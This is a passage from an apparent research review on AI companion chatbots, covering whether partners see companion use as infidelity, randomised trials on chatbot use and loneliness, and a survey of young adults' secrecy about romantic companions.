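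None of these surveys found that people view companions the same way as sex toys or pornography, and only the Canadian one found that people view them the same way as human rivals. Most people seem to place them somewhere in between. Using a companion can also prevent a relationship from starting. Axios (2026) reports that in a Match Group survey of about 1,000 US singles aged 18 to 39, two in five said they would refuse to date someone who used a companion app, as did 51% of women aged 18 to 24. Some of those who would refuse may find the apps off-putting rather than consider their use infidelity.

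### Jealousy of an imagined rival

If people saw a partner's chatbot as a mere gadget, they shouldn't much care how good it was at conversation. Prochazka and Brooks (2024), in *Digital Lovers and Jealousy*, tested whether people do care. They had 349 participants read short descriptions of "virtual friend" chatbots, some of which could engage a user socially and emotionally much better than others. Participants said whether they would feel jealous or angry if their romantic partner used the chatbot, and whether they would want it banned.

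The more emotionally sophisticated the chatbot, the more jealousy and anger people expected to feel, and the more they favoured a ban. The increase was larger among women. A second experiment described sex toys, virtual-reality lovers and sex robots. Expected jealousy also rose with physical sophistication, and was highest for robots. Women expected more jealousy than men at every level, which doesn't fit well with the evolutionary theory that men mind sexual infidelity more and women mind emotional infidelity more.

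This is evidence for the rival view, and a worrying sign for couples as chatbots get better at conversation. But the expected jealousy was generally low, and Prochazka and Brooks conclude that people had little resistance to the idea of these technologies. In the Canadian survey, by contrast, three-quarters of people reacted negatively. The two results may be compatible, because the Canadian survey was about romantic companions rather than virtual friends, and a negative reaction can be much milder than jealousy or anger.

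In a master's thesis at Florida Atlantic University, *Examining Relationship Jealousy Towards Artificial Intelligence Using the Response Escalation Paradigm*, Burress (2024) compared jealousy towards an AI rival and a human one. Participants rated their jealousy at five stages of a story in which the threat to their relationship kept growing. In one version, the partner met a human rival in virtual reality, and in another, the partner met an AI rival there. The human rival provoked more jealousy at the first stage. Jealousy then rose in both versions, but no faster for the human rival.

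Burress concludes that people feel jealous of AI rivals as they do of human ones. The results show that an AI rival can provoke growing jealousy, but not that the two kinds of rival provoke it equally. Jealousy of the human rival started higher, and a study can miss a difference in how fast jealousy grows, particularly a small one. The setting also narrows the gap, because a person whom the partner meets only in virtual reality lacks much of what makes a human rival threatening, and a colleague in the next office might have provoked more jealousy.

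In both experiments, as in the surveys, people predicted how they would feel about something that had not happened to them. The review *Love and Infidelity* shows that research on infidelity often works this way. The predictions could be wrong in either direction. Someone who laughs at the idea of an affair with a chatbot may be upset after reading six months of a partner's messages to one, while someone who expects to be furious may mostly feel pity after reading a few pages of clumsy role-play.

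People may underestimate the hurt. *Unforgiveness Motivations in Romantic Relationships Experiencing Infidelity*, a Spanish study, found that people judge sexual acts to be clearer signs of infidelity than acts involving technology, but that the technological acts also seriously harm people who experience them. That finding isn't specific to chatbots. The client quoted by HealthyWomen is a real case, but she said she had no idea how to feel, a reaction few questionnaires allow for. Therapists also seldom hear from people who found the chats and weren't bothered.

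### Does it depend on what the couple agreed?

Many researchers and therapists would say that there is no general answer to whether a romantic companion is a form of infidelity, because each couple makes its own rules. *Sexual Orientation and Infidelity-Related Behaviors on Social Media Sites* likewise holds that only a couple's own rules and boundaries can define infidelity. This would explain why Canadians in non-monogamous relationships were about half as likely as those in monogamous ones to see a partner's romantic companion as infidelity. Some couples now accept AI companions openly, as Fike (2026) describes in *Meet ‘AI-Poly,’ the Dating Trend*. Denise Marigold, a relationship researcher married for 20 years, set up an AI boyfriend called Nate with her husband's approval (Marigold and Logel, 2026, *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling*). Other things about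 Nate troubled her, but it would be odd to call the arrangement a betrayal.

One reported case is much harder to reconcile with this position. Al-Sibai's *Hanky Panky With Naughty AI Still Counts as Cheating, Therapist Says* retells a Reddit post by a woman who walked in on her husband of 14 years having phone sex with a chatbot. Before they married, the couple had agreed that "emotional cheating" was acceptable as long as nothing physical happened. The husband said he had phone sex with the chatbot almost every night and also talked to it for hours about other things. The couple's rules arguably allowed him to do all this with a human woman, but his wife still wrote that "it felt like a knife went through me".

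The post has disappeared, and Al-Sibai warns that such posts are often anonymous and made up. Even if this one is made up, it would be a useful test because the reaction is easy to believe.

Someone who thinks agreements settle the matter can reply that the husband did break this one. Phone sex might count as physical, and Marisa Cohen, the therapist HuffPost asked about the post, thought partners could reasonably disagree about whether something like this was cheating. The couple also made their agreement long before anyone could have phone sex with a convincing chatbot, so the wife never consented to that. Couples have unspoken rules too, and *Differences in Motivation to Engage in Sexual Activity* counts breaches of implicit norms, including through sexual activity online, as non-consensual non-monogamy.

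These are fair points, but the last one can make the claim that betrayal depends on agreements true by definition. If we assume that every hurt partner had an unspoken rule, agreements no longer predict who will feel betrayed. A better explanation is that the wife's hurt had several causes and the agreement dealt with only some of them. She described the chatbot as "very tailored to his desires", which suggests that she was comparing herself with it. She had also been upset earlier in the marriage to find that he masturbated to pornography. Agreeing to allow emotional affairs doesn't address either of those feelings.

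So an agreement is a good guide to whether someone has broken a promise, but not to whether a partner will be hurt. Cohen advises couples to talk about AI specifically, so that each knows how the other feels. That should prevent some misunderstandings, especially if they go into detail. Tom might not mind Marta flirting with a chatbot but mind very much if she discussed his failings with it. Couples would probably have to repeat the conversation every so often, since a husband who agreed to typed flirtation may feel differently once he can hear the companion's voice.

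## Does talking to a chatbot reduce contact with people? The randomised experiments

The displacement, complement and selection views disagree mainly about whether talking to a chatbot changes how much time users spend with other people. Whether it harms their relationships is a separate question, since an AI girlfriend may hurt a man's wife even if he chats with it only on the train. Randomised experiments can test the three views by assigning some participants to talk to a chatbot and others to do something else. If chatbots displace people, the chatbot group should see less of their friends and family than the other group does. If chatbots help users socialise, the chatbot group should see more of them. If companion users have few friends only because lonely people seek out companions, the assignment should make no difference.

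The results so far lean towards chatbots reducing contact with people, though the effect on the average person is probably small. In the largest experiment, people who had to talk to an AI every day ate alone more often. In the newest, people who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks had more contact with others. The remaining experiments found no harm to people's social lives, but they either were too small to detect a modest effect or compared one kind of chatbot with another.

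### A daily conversation for a month

The largest experiment took place in France. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half, the control group, carried on as usual and could also use AI. Osmonbekov reports that 12,365 people took part. According to the trial's *Questionnaire*, the conversations could be as short as participants liked and about anything personal, such as their day, feelings or worries. Both groups noted each day whether they had discussed anything personal with AI, and the researchers never saw what anyone wrote to it.

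After four weeks, the people assigned to talk to AI were lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the control group, and they ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov reports that they also spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet they found their conversations pleasant, on average more so than the control group did. Enjoying a chatbot is evidently a poor sign that it is helping someone, which is another reason to be cautious about the surveys of contented Replika users.

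Researchers who measure a dozen outcomes can usually find one that changed, so it matters which outcomes they named in advance. Fréget and colleagues registered the trial, as *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, about three weeks before the conversations were due to start. Their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, names life satisfaction, loneliness and the previous day's happiness and depression as the main outcomes. It does not predict the direction of the effects. The conversations might support people or make them brood, and might strengthen their relationships or replace them.

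The team had therefore committed itself to testing the effects on loneliness, depression and life satisfaction. Contact with people was a secondary outcome. Participants reported how many times in the past week they had eaten lunch alone, eaten dinner alone, and met friends or relatives from outside their household. Fréget and colleagues single out the dinners eaten alone. A change in one answer out of three would be weaker evidence than a change in all of them, but the drop in time with friends and family that Osmonbekov describes is also evidence of reduced contact.

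In a trial this big, a result can be statistically significant but tiny. The team expected about 8,000 people to finish and calculated that this would be enough to detect an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations. If the number of dinners people eat alone each week had a standard deviation of three, an effect of that size would be one extra dinner alone every five or six weeks. The actual effects may be larger, but statistical significance alone doesn't mean that they are.

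The effect of the conversations themselves is also larger than the difference between the groups. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare everyone they had asked to talk to AI with everyone they hadn't, whether or not people did as they were asked. That keeps the groups comparable, but it dilutes the effect:

effect of being asked = extra share of people who form the habit × effect of the habit

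If the request led half the group to form a habit they would not otherwise have had, a difference of 0.06 between the groups would mean an effect of 0.12 on that half. The request substantially increased social and emotional use of AI, but the researchers had only participants' own counts of how many days they had complied.

Dropout could have distorted the comparison, because only one group had to hold a conversation every day. If the people who tired of this also skipped the final survey, those who remained would no longer match the control group. A pilot study with 1,000 people found no difference in dropout between the groups, and the plan included a check for such a difference in the main trial.

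The order of the questions is another possible source of bias. In the first survey, the questions about loneliness came before those about AI. In the second, the AI questions came first, and included how often people had discussed their feelings with it and whether it had taken their side in conflicts. Recalling a month of such conversations may make people feel lonelier, but it seems less likely to make them remember eating more dinners alone.

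### The chatbot or the daily reflection

The French trial was large, but its control group had no conversation or diary of its own, so the trial can't separate the effect of talking to AI from the effect of thinking about one's own life every day. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, and leave someone slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. Writing a diary might also have these effects.

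An experiment that Li, Dunn and colleagues published in 2026 did include a diary group. According to the paper's abstract, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting with a chatbot called Sam, texting with a randomly chosen first-year student, or writing a brief journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to be consistently supportive, using findings from relationship research.

Only the students who texted with another student became less lonely. According to PsyPost, the students who texted with Sam ended the two weeks as lonely as those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. But their mood improved right after each chat, as it did for the students with a human partner. This fits the brief relief that De Freitas and colleagues found in their 15-minute experiments, and again suggests that such relief doesn't build up over time.

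Sam was no worse than a journal, which is weak evidence that the harm in France came from daily reflection and not from the AI. It is weak because a sentence a day gives people little chance to brood.

UBC News reports that Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. But students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person, and Li thinks those paired with a person benefited from caring for someone as well as being cared for. A simpler explanation is that the human partner was a possible friend at the same university. Students paired with a person were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended.

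Judging by the students' results, a user probably loses something if a chatbot takes the place of even a random acquaintance. But the researchers decided who would talk to whom, so the experiment can't show whether students would have replaced anyone with a chatbot if they had chosen for themselves.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, provide better evidence about brooding. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person either to discuss emotional and personal subjects or to debate British policy. At the end, the people who had discussed emotional and personal subjects had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations), a measure that combined depression, anxiety and general well-being.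 Since both groups talked to chatbots, the difference must come from the subject of the conversations.

That could mean that personal conversations do harm or that political ones do good. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with another 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once, at the start of the month. The people who debated policy were better off than this comparison group, while those who discussed their feelings were about the same. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so this comparison is less reliable than the main one. It tentatively suggests that a month of personal conversations had no effect on people's emotional health, whereas in France it made them worse off.

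Kirk and colleagues also adjusted the model's internal activity directly to vary how much the chatbot behaved like a companion. At the least friendly setting it was cold and formal, while at the friendliest it joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. If a companion's warmth draws people away from their friends, the friendlier versions should have had this effect more strongly.

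The researchers combined loneliness and a measure of social connections into a single score for social health. Users of the friendlier versions of the chatbot scored 0.04 standard deviations higher than users of the colder ones, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. A friendly manner is therefore unlikely to noticeably harm the average person's social life over four weeks. This comparison can't show whether even the coldest version reduced contact with people.

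### Seeing a mind in the chatbot

Only one of these experiments used a commercial companion app. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to text with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The games are a good comparison because they also involve sitting alone and typing words into a phone or computer. The researchers checked compliance through time-stamped screenshots. The 155 people who finished the study did their task on more than six days a week.

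The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health, or how they thought the task had affected their relationships. The social health questionnaire covered satisfaction with friends, relatives and partners, and whether people would have support in a crisis. It did not measure how often they saw anyone, so if participants didn't mind seeing their friends less, Replika could have reduced that time by an evening a week without the researchers noticing.

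One difference was that, after the first and second weeks, the Replika group scored nearly half a point higher on a five-point scale of wanting someone to talk to, wanting support and wanting company. By the end of the third week, the difference was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano describe the higher scores as a greater desire to connect with other people, which would support the complement view. But the questions didn't mention other people, so the answers could equally mean that Replika had left its users wanting company, or that they were looking forward to talking to Replika.

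Guingrich and Graziano argue that the overall result hides a process that depends on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in a chatbot. They measured it by asking whether Replika could feel pain or love, was conscious, and could plan or act morally. People who most wanted company on the first day tended to see Replika as more human over the following weeks (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more human reported stronger effects on their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends (0.52), and mostly thought the effects were good.

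The researchers then estimated how much of the link between wanting company and reporting social effects ran through anthropomorphism. Each additional point of wanting company went with 0.54 points more anthropomorphism, and each point of anthropomorphism went with 0.30 points more reported effect:

0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

The total link was 0.29, so seeing Replika as human accounted for a little over half of it. The theory is that people who treat a chatbot as having a mind use the same social habits with it as with people, and that these habits, good or bad, then carry over to their interactions with people.

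The theory is plausible, but the experiment is a weaker test of it than it may seem. People were randomly assigned to use Replika, but the experiment did not randomise whether they saw a mind in it, so the links found within the Replika group are correlations, like those in a survey. People who are enthusiastic about the app may both describe it as human and credit it with helping their friendships. Anthropomorphism was also not linked to scores on the social health questionnaire, which might be expected to show real improvements in friendships. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the researchers compared people's average scores rather than changes in each person's score.

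The word-game group gives another reason for doubt. Players who attributed more mental qualities to the games also reported larger effects on their social lives (0.33). It is hard to believe that attributing a mind to Wordle changes how anyone gets on with their family. A more likely explanation is that some people choose high numbers on most questions, which may also account for part of the Replika result.

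Lonelier people did not see Replika as more human. The 31 Replika users whom the researchers classed as psychologically vulnerable also did not report larger social effects than the other 47. The study had so few people that it could have missed a considerable difference.

### Assigned use and chosen use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups that used ChatGPT for four weeks. The groups differed in whether participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more expressive one, and in whether they discussed personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, but participants chose how much more to use it. Every group used ChatGPT, so the experiment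 can't show its effects compared with not using it.

The nine combinations made no significant difference to loneliness, socialising with real people or dependence on the chatbot. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The paper's first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had reported differences between the conditions. For example, people who used either voice were less lonely than those who typed, after adjustment for how long they used ChatGPT. This kind of adjustment can create a difference where none exists. People with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people who typed used it for 4.4. If we compare two people who each used it for six minutes, we are comparing an ordinary voice user with an unusually keen text user. If keen users tend to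 be lonelier, the voice will seem to protect against loneliness even if it has no effect.

Heavy use of ChatGPT was not randomly assigned, so its link with less socialising is no better evidence of cause than the similar link Zhang and colleagues found among Character.AI users. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, but that can't account for changes during the month, such as lonely spells, which Folk and Dunn found tend to precede chatbot use.

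The links were also weak. In the first version, daily use had a coefficient of −0.05 for socialising and 0.03 for loneliness, and Guingrich and Graziano note that associations of this size may reflect only small changes in behaviour. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample during the month, but this could be due to the season as easily as to ChatGPT.

If assigned use does little and heavy use goes with worse outcomes, one explanation is that the people who choose to talk for longer were already going to have a worse month (a selection effect). But assigned use also differs from chosen use in ways that could hide a real effect, most obviously in amount. Participants in Fang and colleagues' experiment averaged about five minutes a day, which is unlikely to replace a friend. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, about as much as the average Character.AI user in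 Zhang and colleagues' survey.

Most people who are assigned a companion also don't want one. Four weeks after the Replika experiment ended, Guingrich and Graziano found that 14 of the 65 people who replied from the Replika group had kept using it, while 40 of the 65 who replied from the word-game group had kept playing. This suggests that Replika isn't very addictive for the average person. It also means that the experiment mostly measured how a companion affects people who don't much care whether they have one, rather than the users whose families worry about them.

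Attachment may also take longer to develop than an experiment lasts. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. On a 100-point scale, people with the friendlier chatbots scored about 6 points higher than people with the colder ones, and by the end of the month they were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet the friendlier chatbots became less appealing with use. In 23% of participants, sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month while enjoyment fell, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible early sign of dependence. For about every 23 people given a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person showed this pattern.

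None of this had measurably harmed anyone's social health after four weeks. But people who want something more and more while enjoying it less could well start giving up other things for it, and a month may be too short to see that happen.

### Taking ChatGPT away

One way to avoid the problem of assigned use is to recruit people who already use a chatbot and have some of them stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 American ChatGPT users who had used it for at least a month and at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers told 306 of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services and detected messages that participants sent from their ChatGPT accounts on other devices.

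Giving up AI for two weeks made people slightly less lonely and increased their contact with others.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of contact in person | 0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | 0.10 | Yes |
| Number of social interactions, from daily reports | 0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | 0.13 | No |
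| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 | No |

An effect of 0.18 would take someone from the 50th percentile for in-person contact to about the 57th. The average difference in time spent socialising over the two weeks was not significant, but the gap between the groups widened significantly as the days went by. These results only partly support Zhao and colleagues' other conclusion, that people spent more time socialising. Mood and general well-being didn't change.

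These participants were not companion users. More than four-fifths said they used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. So if ChatGPT had been replacing contact with people, this was mostly not because participants treated it as a friend. Their comments suggest that it may have replaced requests for help. In 7.7% of comments, people described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as a recipe or ideas for work. Others said they had more free time or felt more present in conversation. About 42% of comments described better social interactions, and another 42% described little or no change.

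Asking for small favours, such as a recipe, gives people a reason to talk. Marta might once have phoned her sister to ask how to get red wine out of a tablecloth, and talked for half an hour.

Relative to the control group, stopping ChatGPT reduced loneliness more among people who had had an account for longer than among newer users. The number of minutes they had spent on it each day made no difference. If the only problem were that ChatGPT takes up time, the heaviest daily users should have gained most from stopping. The result fits better with the idea that long-standing users had got out of the habit of asking people things, although they may also differ from newer users in other ways.

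One weakness of the trial is that more people dropped out of the control group. Only 74% of that group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks. The difference in pay may be the reason, since the two-week group earned a bonus of $80 and the control group earned less than $6 for their single day. If the control group had stayed at the same rate, about 37 more of its members would have answered. Their absence could explain the whole effect on loneliness only if their loneliness had fallen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation more than that of the people who stayed. That is unlikely, and Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data to allow for dropout. A smaller difference could still account for part of the effect.

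All the outcomes were also self-reported, by participants who knew what they had given up and may have thought they should be socialising more. But if they had been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, they would probably have reported feeling happier too.

Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the people who had given it up for longer were still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They said they were using ChatGPT less, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the usage records of those who shared them, so it is unclear why the benefit lasted. They may have kept up the contacts they had made, or the answers may be unrepresentative, since only about 76% of one group and 66% of the other took part in the follow-up.

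The results may not hold for people who are attached to a companion. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, and someone in love with a chatbot would probably refuse. They would also lose a source of comfort if they stopped, and might feel lonelier for a while even if they ended up seeing more of their friends.

### What small experiments can miss

The experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they differ greatly in how small an effect they could detect. For two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the smallest difference that a study has a four-in-five chance of detecting is roughly

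2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

standard deviations. This gives very different figures for the four experiments that compared a chatbot with something else.

| Experiment | People in each group | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 78 and 77 | 0.45 |
| Li, Dunn and colleagues | About 99 | 0.40 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 263 and 237 | 0.25 |
| Fréget and colleagues | About 4,000 (planned) | 0.06 |

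Researchers can detect smaller differences than these by adjusting for each person's starting point. If loneliness at the start has a correlation of 0.8 with loneliness at the end, the adjustment reduces the smallest detectable difference by 40%, which would bring Zhao and colleagues' figure down to 0.15. Zhao and colleagues also measured people several times, which reduces it further.

Suppose that chatting with Replika every day makes people lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, the size of the effect that Zhao and colleagues found for ChatGPT. An experiment as small as Guingrich and Graziano's would detect this only about one time in ten. Their result is good evidence that three weeks of Replika doesn't badly damage the average person's social life, but it is very weak evidence against an effect this small. The same is true of the comparison between Sam and the journal.

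A small study that does find an effect can overstate it. When the true effect is near the limit of what a study can detect, the result tends to be significant only when chance has exaggerated the effect. The 0.10 for loneliness in the ChatGPT experiment may therefore be somewhat too high.

Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues (2025) that had a similar design to the French trial but a somewhat different result. In it, 89 people used general chatbots for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The people assigned to chat said they liked spending time with others, and liked it more as the weeks passed. The study was exploratory, and people who like company more do not necessarily spend more time with others. It also carries much less weight than the French trial because it had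 149 participants, against more than 12,000.

None of the longer trials found more contact or less loneliness in the chatbot group, so they give the complement view no more support than Folk and Dunn's study does. Very shy or housebound people might still benefit, but researchers did not set out to recruit them for any of these trials. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare participants by how lonely they are and by whether they live as a couple, and their sample is large enough to make such comparisons worthwhile.

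Selection can't explain why contact fell in France or rose when Americans gave up ChatGPT, because the experiments assigned people to groups at random. But these effects are too small to account for all of the difference between companion users' social lives and other people's, unless companions affect the people who choose them much more than general chatbots affected the people in these trials. They might, because a companion competes with friends for affection as well as for small favours, and some users talk to theirs for hours. On the other hand, many of those users had few friends to begin with, so they had less contact to lose, while nearly everyone who asks ChatGPT for everyday help knows someone they could ask instead.

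## Couples in which one partner uses a romantic companion

The evidence on couples comes from surveys and from accounts by users, partners and therapists. The largest source by far is *Secret Soulmates*, a May 2026 report by Brian Willoughby and four colleagues for the Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. They found that young adults who regularly use a romantic companion report less stable relationships and worse communication with their human partners. The difference is probably real but smaller than the published percentages suggest, and it may exist mainly because people in shaky relationships are more likely to take up a companion.

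### Who has a companion as well as a partner

The survey questioned 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. They rated, on a four-point scale from "never" to "often", how often they had chatted with a romantic companion that acts like a committed partner. The 15% who chose "often" are the survey's regular users, and another 34% had at least tried it. Thirteen per cent often role-played romantically or sexually with a companion, and 8% often masturbated while talking to one. ChatGPT was the most common platform.

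Based on other surveys, the researchers believe that "often" means at least once a month, so regular users may include both people who flirt with ChatGPT every few weeks and people who consider themselves married to it. Regular use was about five percentage points more common among men than among women. It was also more common among married people than among people who were dating.

An earlier survey by some of the same researchers also suggests that having a partner doesn't stop people from using romantic companions. In *Artificial connections*, Willoughby, Dover and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,969 US adults of all ages and found that those in committed relationships were more likely than single people to chat with romantic AI. Dolan (2025), in *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health*, points out that this challenges the idea that people turn to romantic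 AI mainly because they are lonely or single. But religious people were also more likely to report such chats, which is odd if they tend to disapprove of them, as religious Canadians do. Both results could appear if some respondents answered "yes" to nearly every question, because they would report having a partner, being religious and chatting with romantic AI.

In the 2025 survey, people who had chatted with a romantic AI did so for about 50 minutes a week on average, or seven minutes a day. That can't take much time away from a spouse. If companions harm the typical couple, the more likely causes are secrecy, the user comparing the partner with the companion, or the user confiding less in the partner.

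In *Secret Soulmates*, 68% of partnered users agreed that companions enhanced their human relationships, but 54% said that companions sometimes or often replaced specific human relationships. At least 22% must have said both (68 + 54 − 100).

These answers can both be true. The question about replacement wasn't specifically about partners, so a woman could have meant that she now tells a companion what she used to tell a friend. Most of the 54% chose "sometimes". Only about a fifth of the men and 13% of the women said that companions often replaced someone, and a third of the women said that companions never did. The 68% figure is also based only on users' own impressions.

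### What the partner knows

Of the regular users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about the companion, 11% said their partner was only somewhat aware, and 14% said mostly but not fully aware. The remaining 45% said their partner knew everything. Since regular users make up about 15% of the sample, roughly one in twenty respondents was hiding a companion completely. Users whose partners knew something estimated that, on average, the partners knew of about 37% of their companion use.

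Deseret News (2026) and the summary of *Secret Soulmates* both report that 69% of all users considered it important for their partner not to learn the full extent of their use. According to the paper's main text, the figure applies only to regular users who were hiding something. In that case, since 55% of regular users were hiding something, about 38% of all regular users (0.55 × 0.69) were hiding something and considered this secrecy important.

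Half of the regular users thought their partner would react positively to learning about the companion, and only 32% thought it was bad to keep one secret. Yet among those who hadn't fully told their partner, 52% expected disapproval and 34% expected the news to damage the relationship. The researchers treat this as a contradiction, but the answers come partly from different people. The regular users include some whose partners already know and don't mind, and they can safely predict a good reaction.

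Some users seem to be deceiving themselves. Willoughby told Deseret News that these users don't think of their chats as cheating but wouldn't want a partner to read them, "because it's going to feel and read as if I'm cheating on them". Other cases may involve little active deception. About 42% of frequent users said that keeping the secret took little or no effort, which could mean that nobody had asked.

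Secrecy was less common in *Large Language Lovers* (2026), which reports interviews with 13 people in relationships with AI. Five of them had human partners, and only one of the five had not told their spouse. But people who hide a companion from their partner are less likely to volunteer for an interview about it, so the survey is the better guide to how common secrecy is.

### What "46% less likely" means

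The researchers compared respondents who often chatted and often role-played with a companion (9%, or about 220 people) with the rest. After adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance, they estimated how likely each group was to have a high-quality relationship on three measures. They report that such heavy use lowered the likelihood of a stable relationship by 46%.

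That figure is a fall in the odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The predicted probability of being in a highly stable relationship was 28.2% for heavy users and 42.4% for everyone else, so it was 14.2 percentage points, or about a third, lower for heavy users. The odds were about 0.39 (0.282 ÷ 0.718) for heavy users and 0.74 (0.424 ÷ 0.576) for everyone else. That makes the odds nearly half as high for heavy users, which matches the published 46% reduction apart from rounding.

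| Measure of high quality | Everyone else | Heavy users | Change in percentage points | Relative change in probability | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 42.4% | 28.2% | −14.2 | −33% | −46% |
| Communication | 82.4% | 73.9% | −8.5 | −10% | −40% |
| Satisfaction | 49.3% | 56.9% | +7.6 | +15% | +36% |

Odds and probability differ most for common outcomes, so the figure for communication is the most misleading. The researchers describe a 40% decrease in the likelihood of high-quality communication, but nearly three-quarters of heavy users had it, a share only a tenth lower than among other people.

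Most people who weren't heavy users also fell short of "highly stable", so falling short of it doesn't mean that a couple is about to separate. The published chart labels the comparison group "No AI Use", but the group included occasional users and even people who chatted often but seldom role-played. If lighter use also goes with less stability, a comparison with true non-users would show a larger gap.

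These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only about 220 heavy users. Calculated roughly from the group sizes, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for the differences in stability and communication, and 7 for satisfaction. The stability gap is clearly larger than chance would produce, but the rise in satisfaction is only just larger.

A modest difference in who becomes a heavy user could explain the stability gap. If companions had no effect on stability, the survey's figures would mean that about 11% of people in less stable relationships became heavy users, compared with 6% of people in highly stable ones. That is easy to believe, since people thinking about leaving have more reason to look for affection elsewhere. The figures are equally consistent with companions making relationships less stable, and Willoughby told Deseret News that the direction isn't clear. The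 Institute for Family Studies adds that some users may have had the companion before they met their partner, in which case problems in the relationship or dissatisfaction with the partner wouldn't explain why they started.

### More satisfied but less stable

It may seem strange that heavy users were more satisfied with relationships that were less stable. But people stay or leave for other reasons besides happiness. One of the researchers, Rebekah Hakala, analysed the same 2,431 people's answers for a master's thesis that draws on the investment model of commitment, a theory from relationship psychology. In simplified form:

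commitment = satisfaction + investments − appeal of the alternatives

Investments are what a person would lose by leaving, such as a home or shared friends. A man can be content with his wife and still think about leaving if the alternatives start to look better. A companion could make them look better by making life alone seem less lonely, or by convincing him that a more attentive partner must exist.

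The researchers think this happens because companions provide what they call "fragile satisfaction". After a quarrel, the user goes to the companion for comfort and comes away feeling that the relationship is fine, but the cause of the quarrel remains. The Institute for Family Studies compares this to "triangulation", the therapists' term for confiding in a third party to avoid dealing with a problem directly. Marta, who takes her complaints about Tom to ChatGPT, fits the description.

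One of the survey's results fits this explanation poorly. When the researchers analysed the satisfaction questions separately, heavy use was associated with higher satisfaction only for physical intimacy. If companions worked by soothing people after quarrels, heavy users should also be happier with how they and their partners communicate. They weren't, and they scored worse on the separate communication scale.

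A simpler possibility is that heavy users tend to have a stronger interest in sex. They reported more masturbation, more pornography use and slightly more sex with their partners than other respondents. Such people might seek out erotic chats, enjoy the physical side of their relationship, and think more about other possible partners. That would produce higher satisfaction with intimacy and lower stability even if the companion caused neither. A stronger interest in sex doesn't explain the worse communication, but people who find it hard to talk to their partner have a reason to talk to a chatbot.

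Some of the pattern could also come from respondents who choose high numbers on most questions. They would appear to use companions and pornography often and to be very satisfied. They would also appear to have an unstable relationship, because stability scales usually ask how often someone thinks of leaving. The researchers used attention checks and removed people who kept choosing the highest or lowest answer, which reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

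Any rise in satisfaction may be small. Hakala (2026), in *The Artificial Maintenance of Relationship Satisfaction*, found that companion use was associated with lower stability, but not significantly with satisfaction, except among people who perceived companions as highly realistic. The stability result therefore holds in two analyses of the same data, while the satisfaction result largely depends on the method.

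### How far to trust the survey

*Secret Soulmates* is a single survey that only one member of each couple answered. A user who is hiding a companion can report her own thoughts of leaving, but not how the relationship looks to a partner who doesn't know about it. The respondents came from Qualtrics' opt-in panels, which have the same problems with rare behaviours as other commercial surveys. Quotas matched recruits to the US population by sex, region and ethnicity, but the partnered group was unusual in other ways. For example, 15% described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, a much higher share than in most national surveys of young adults.

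Several percentages also differ between the executive summary and the main text.

| What users said | Summary | Main text |
|---|---|---|
| It is easier to talk about feelings with the companion than with people | 68% | 88% |
| They are more open with the companion than with people | 66% | 88% |
| They wish conversations with their partner were more like those with the AI | 56% | 68% |
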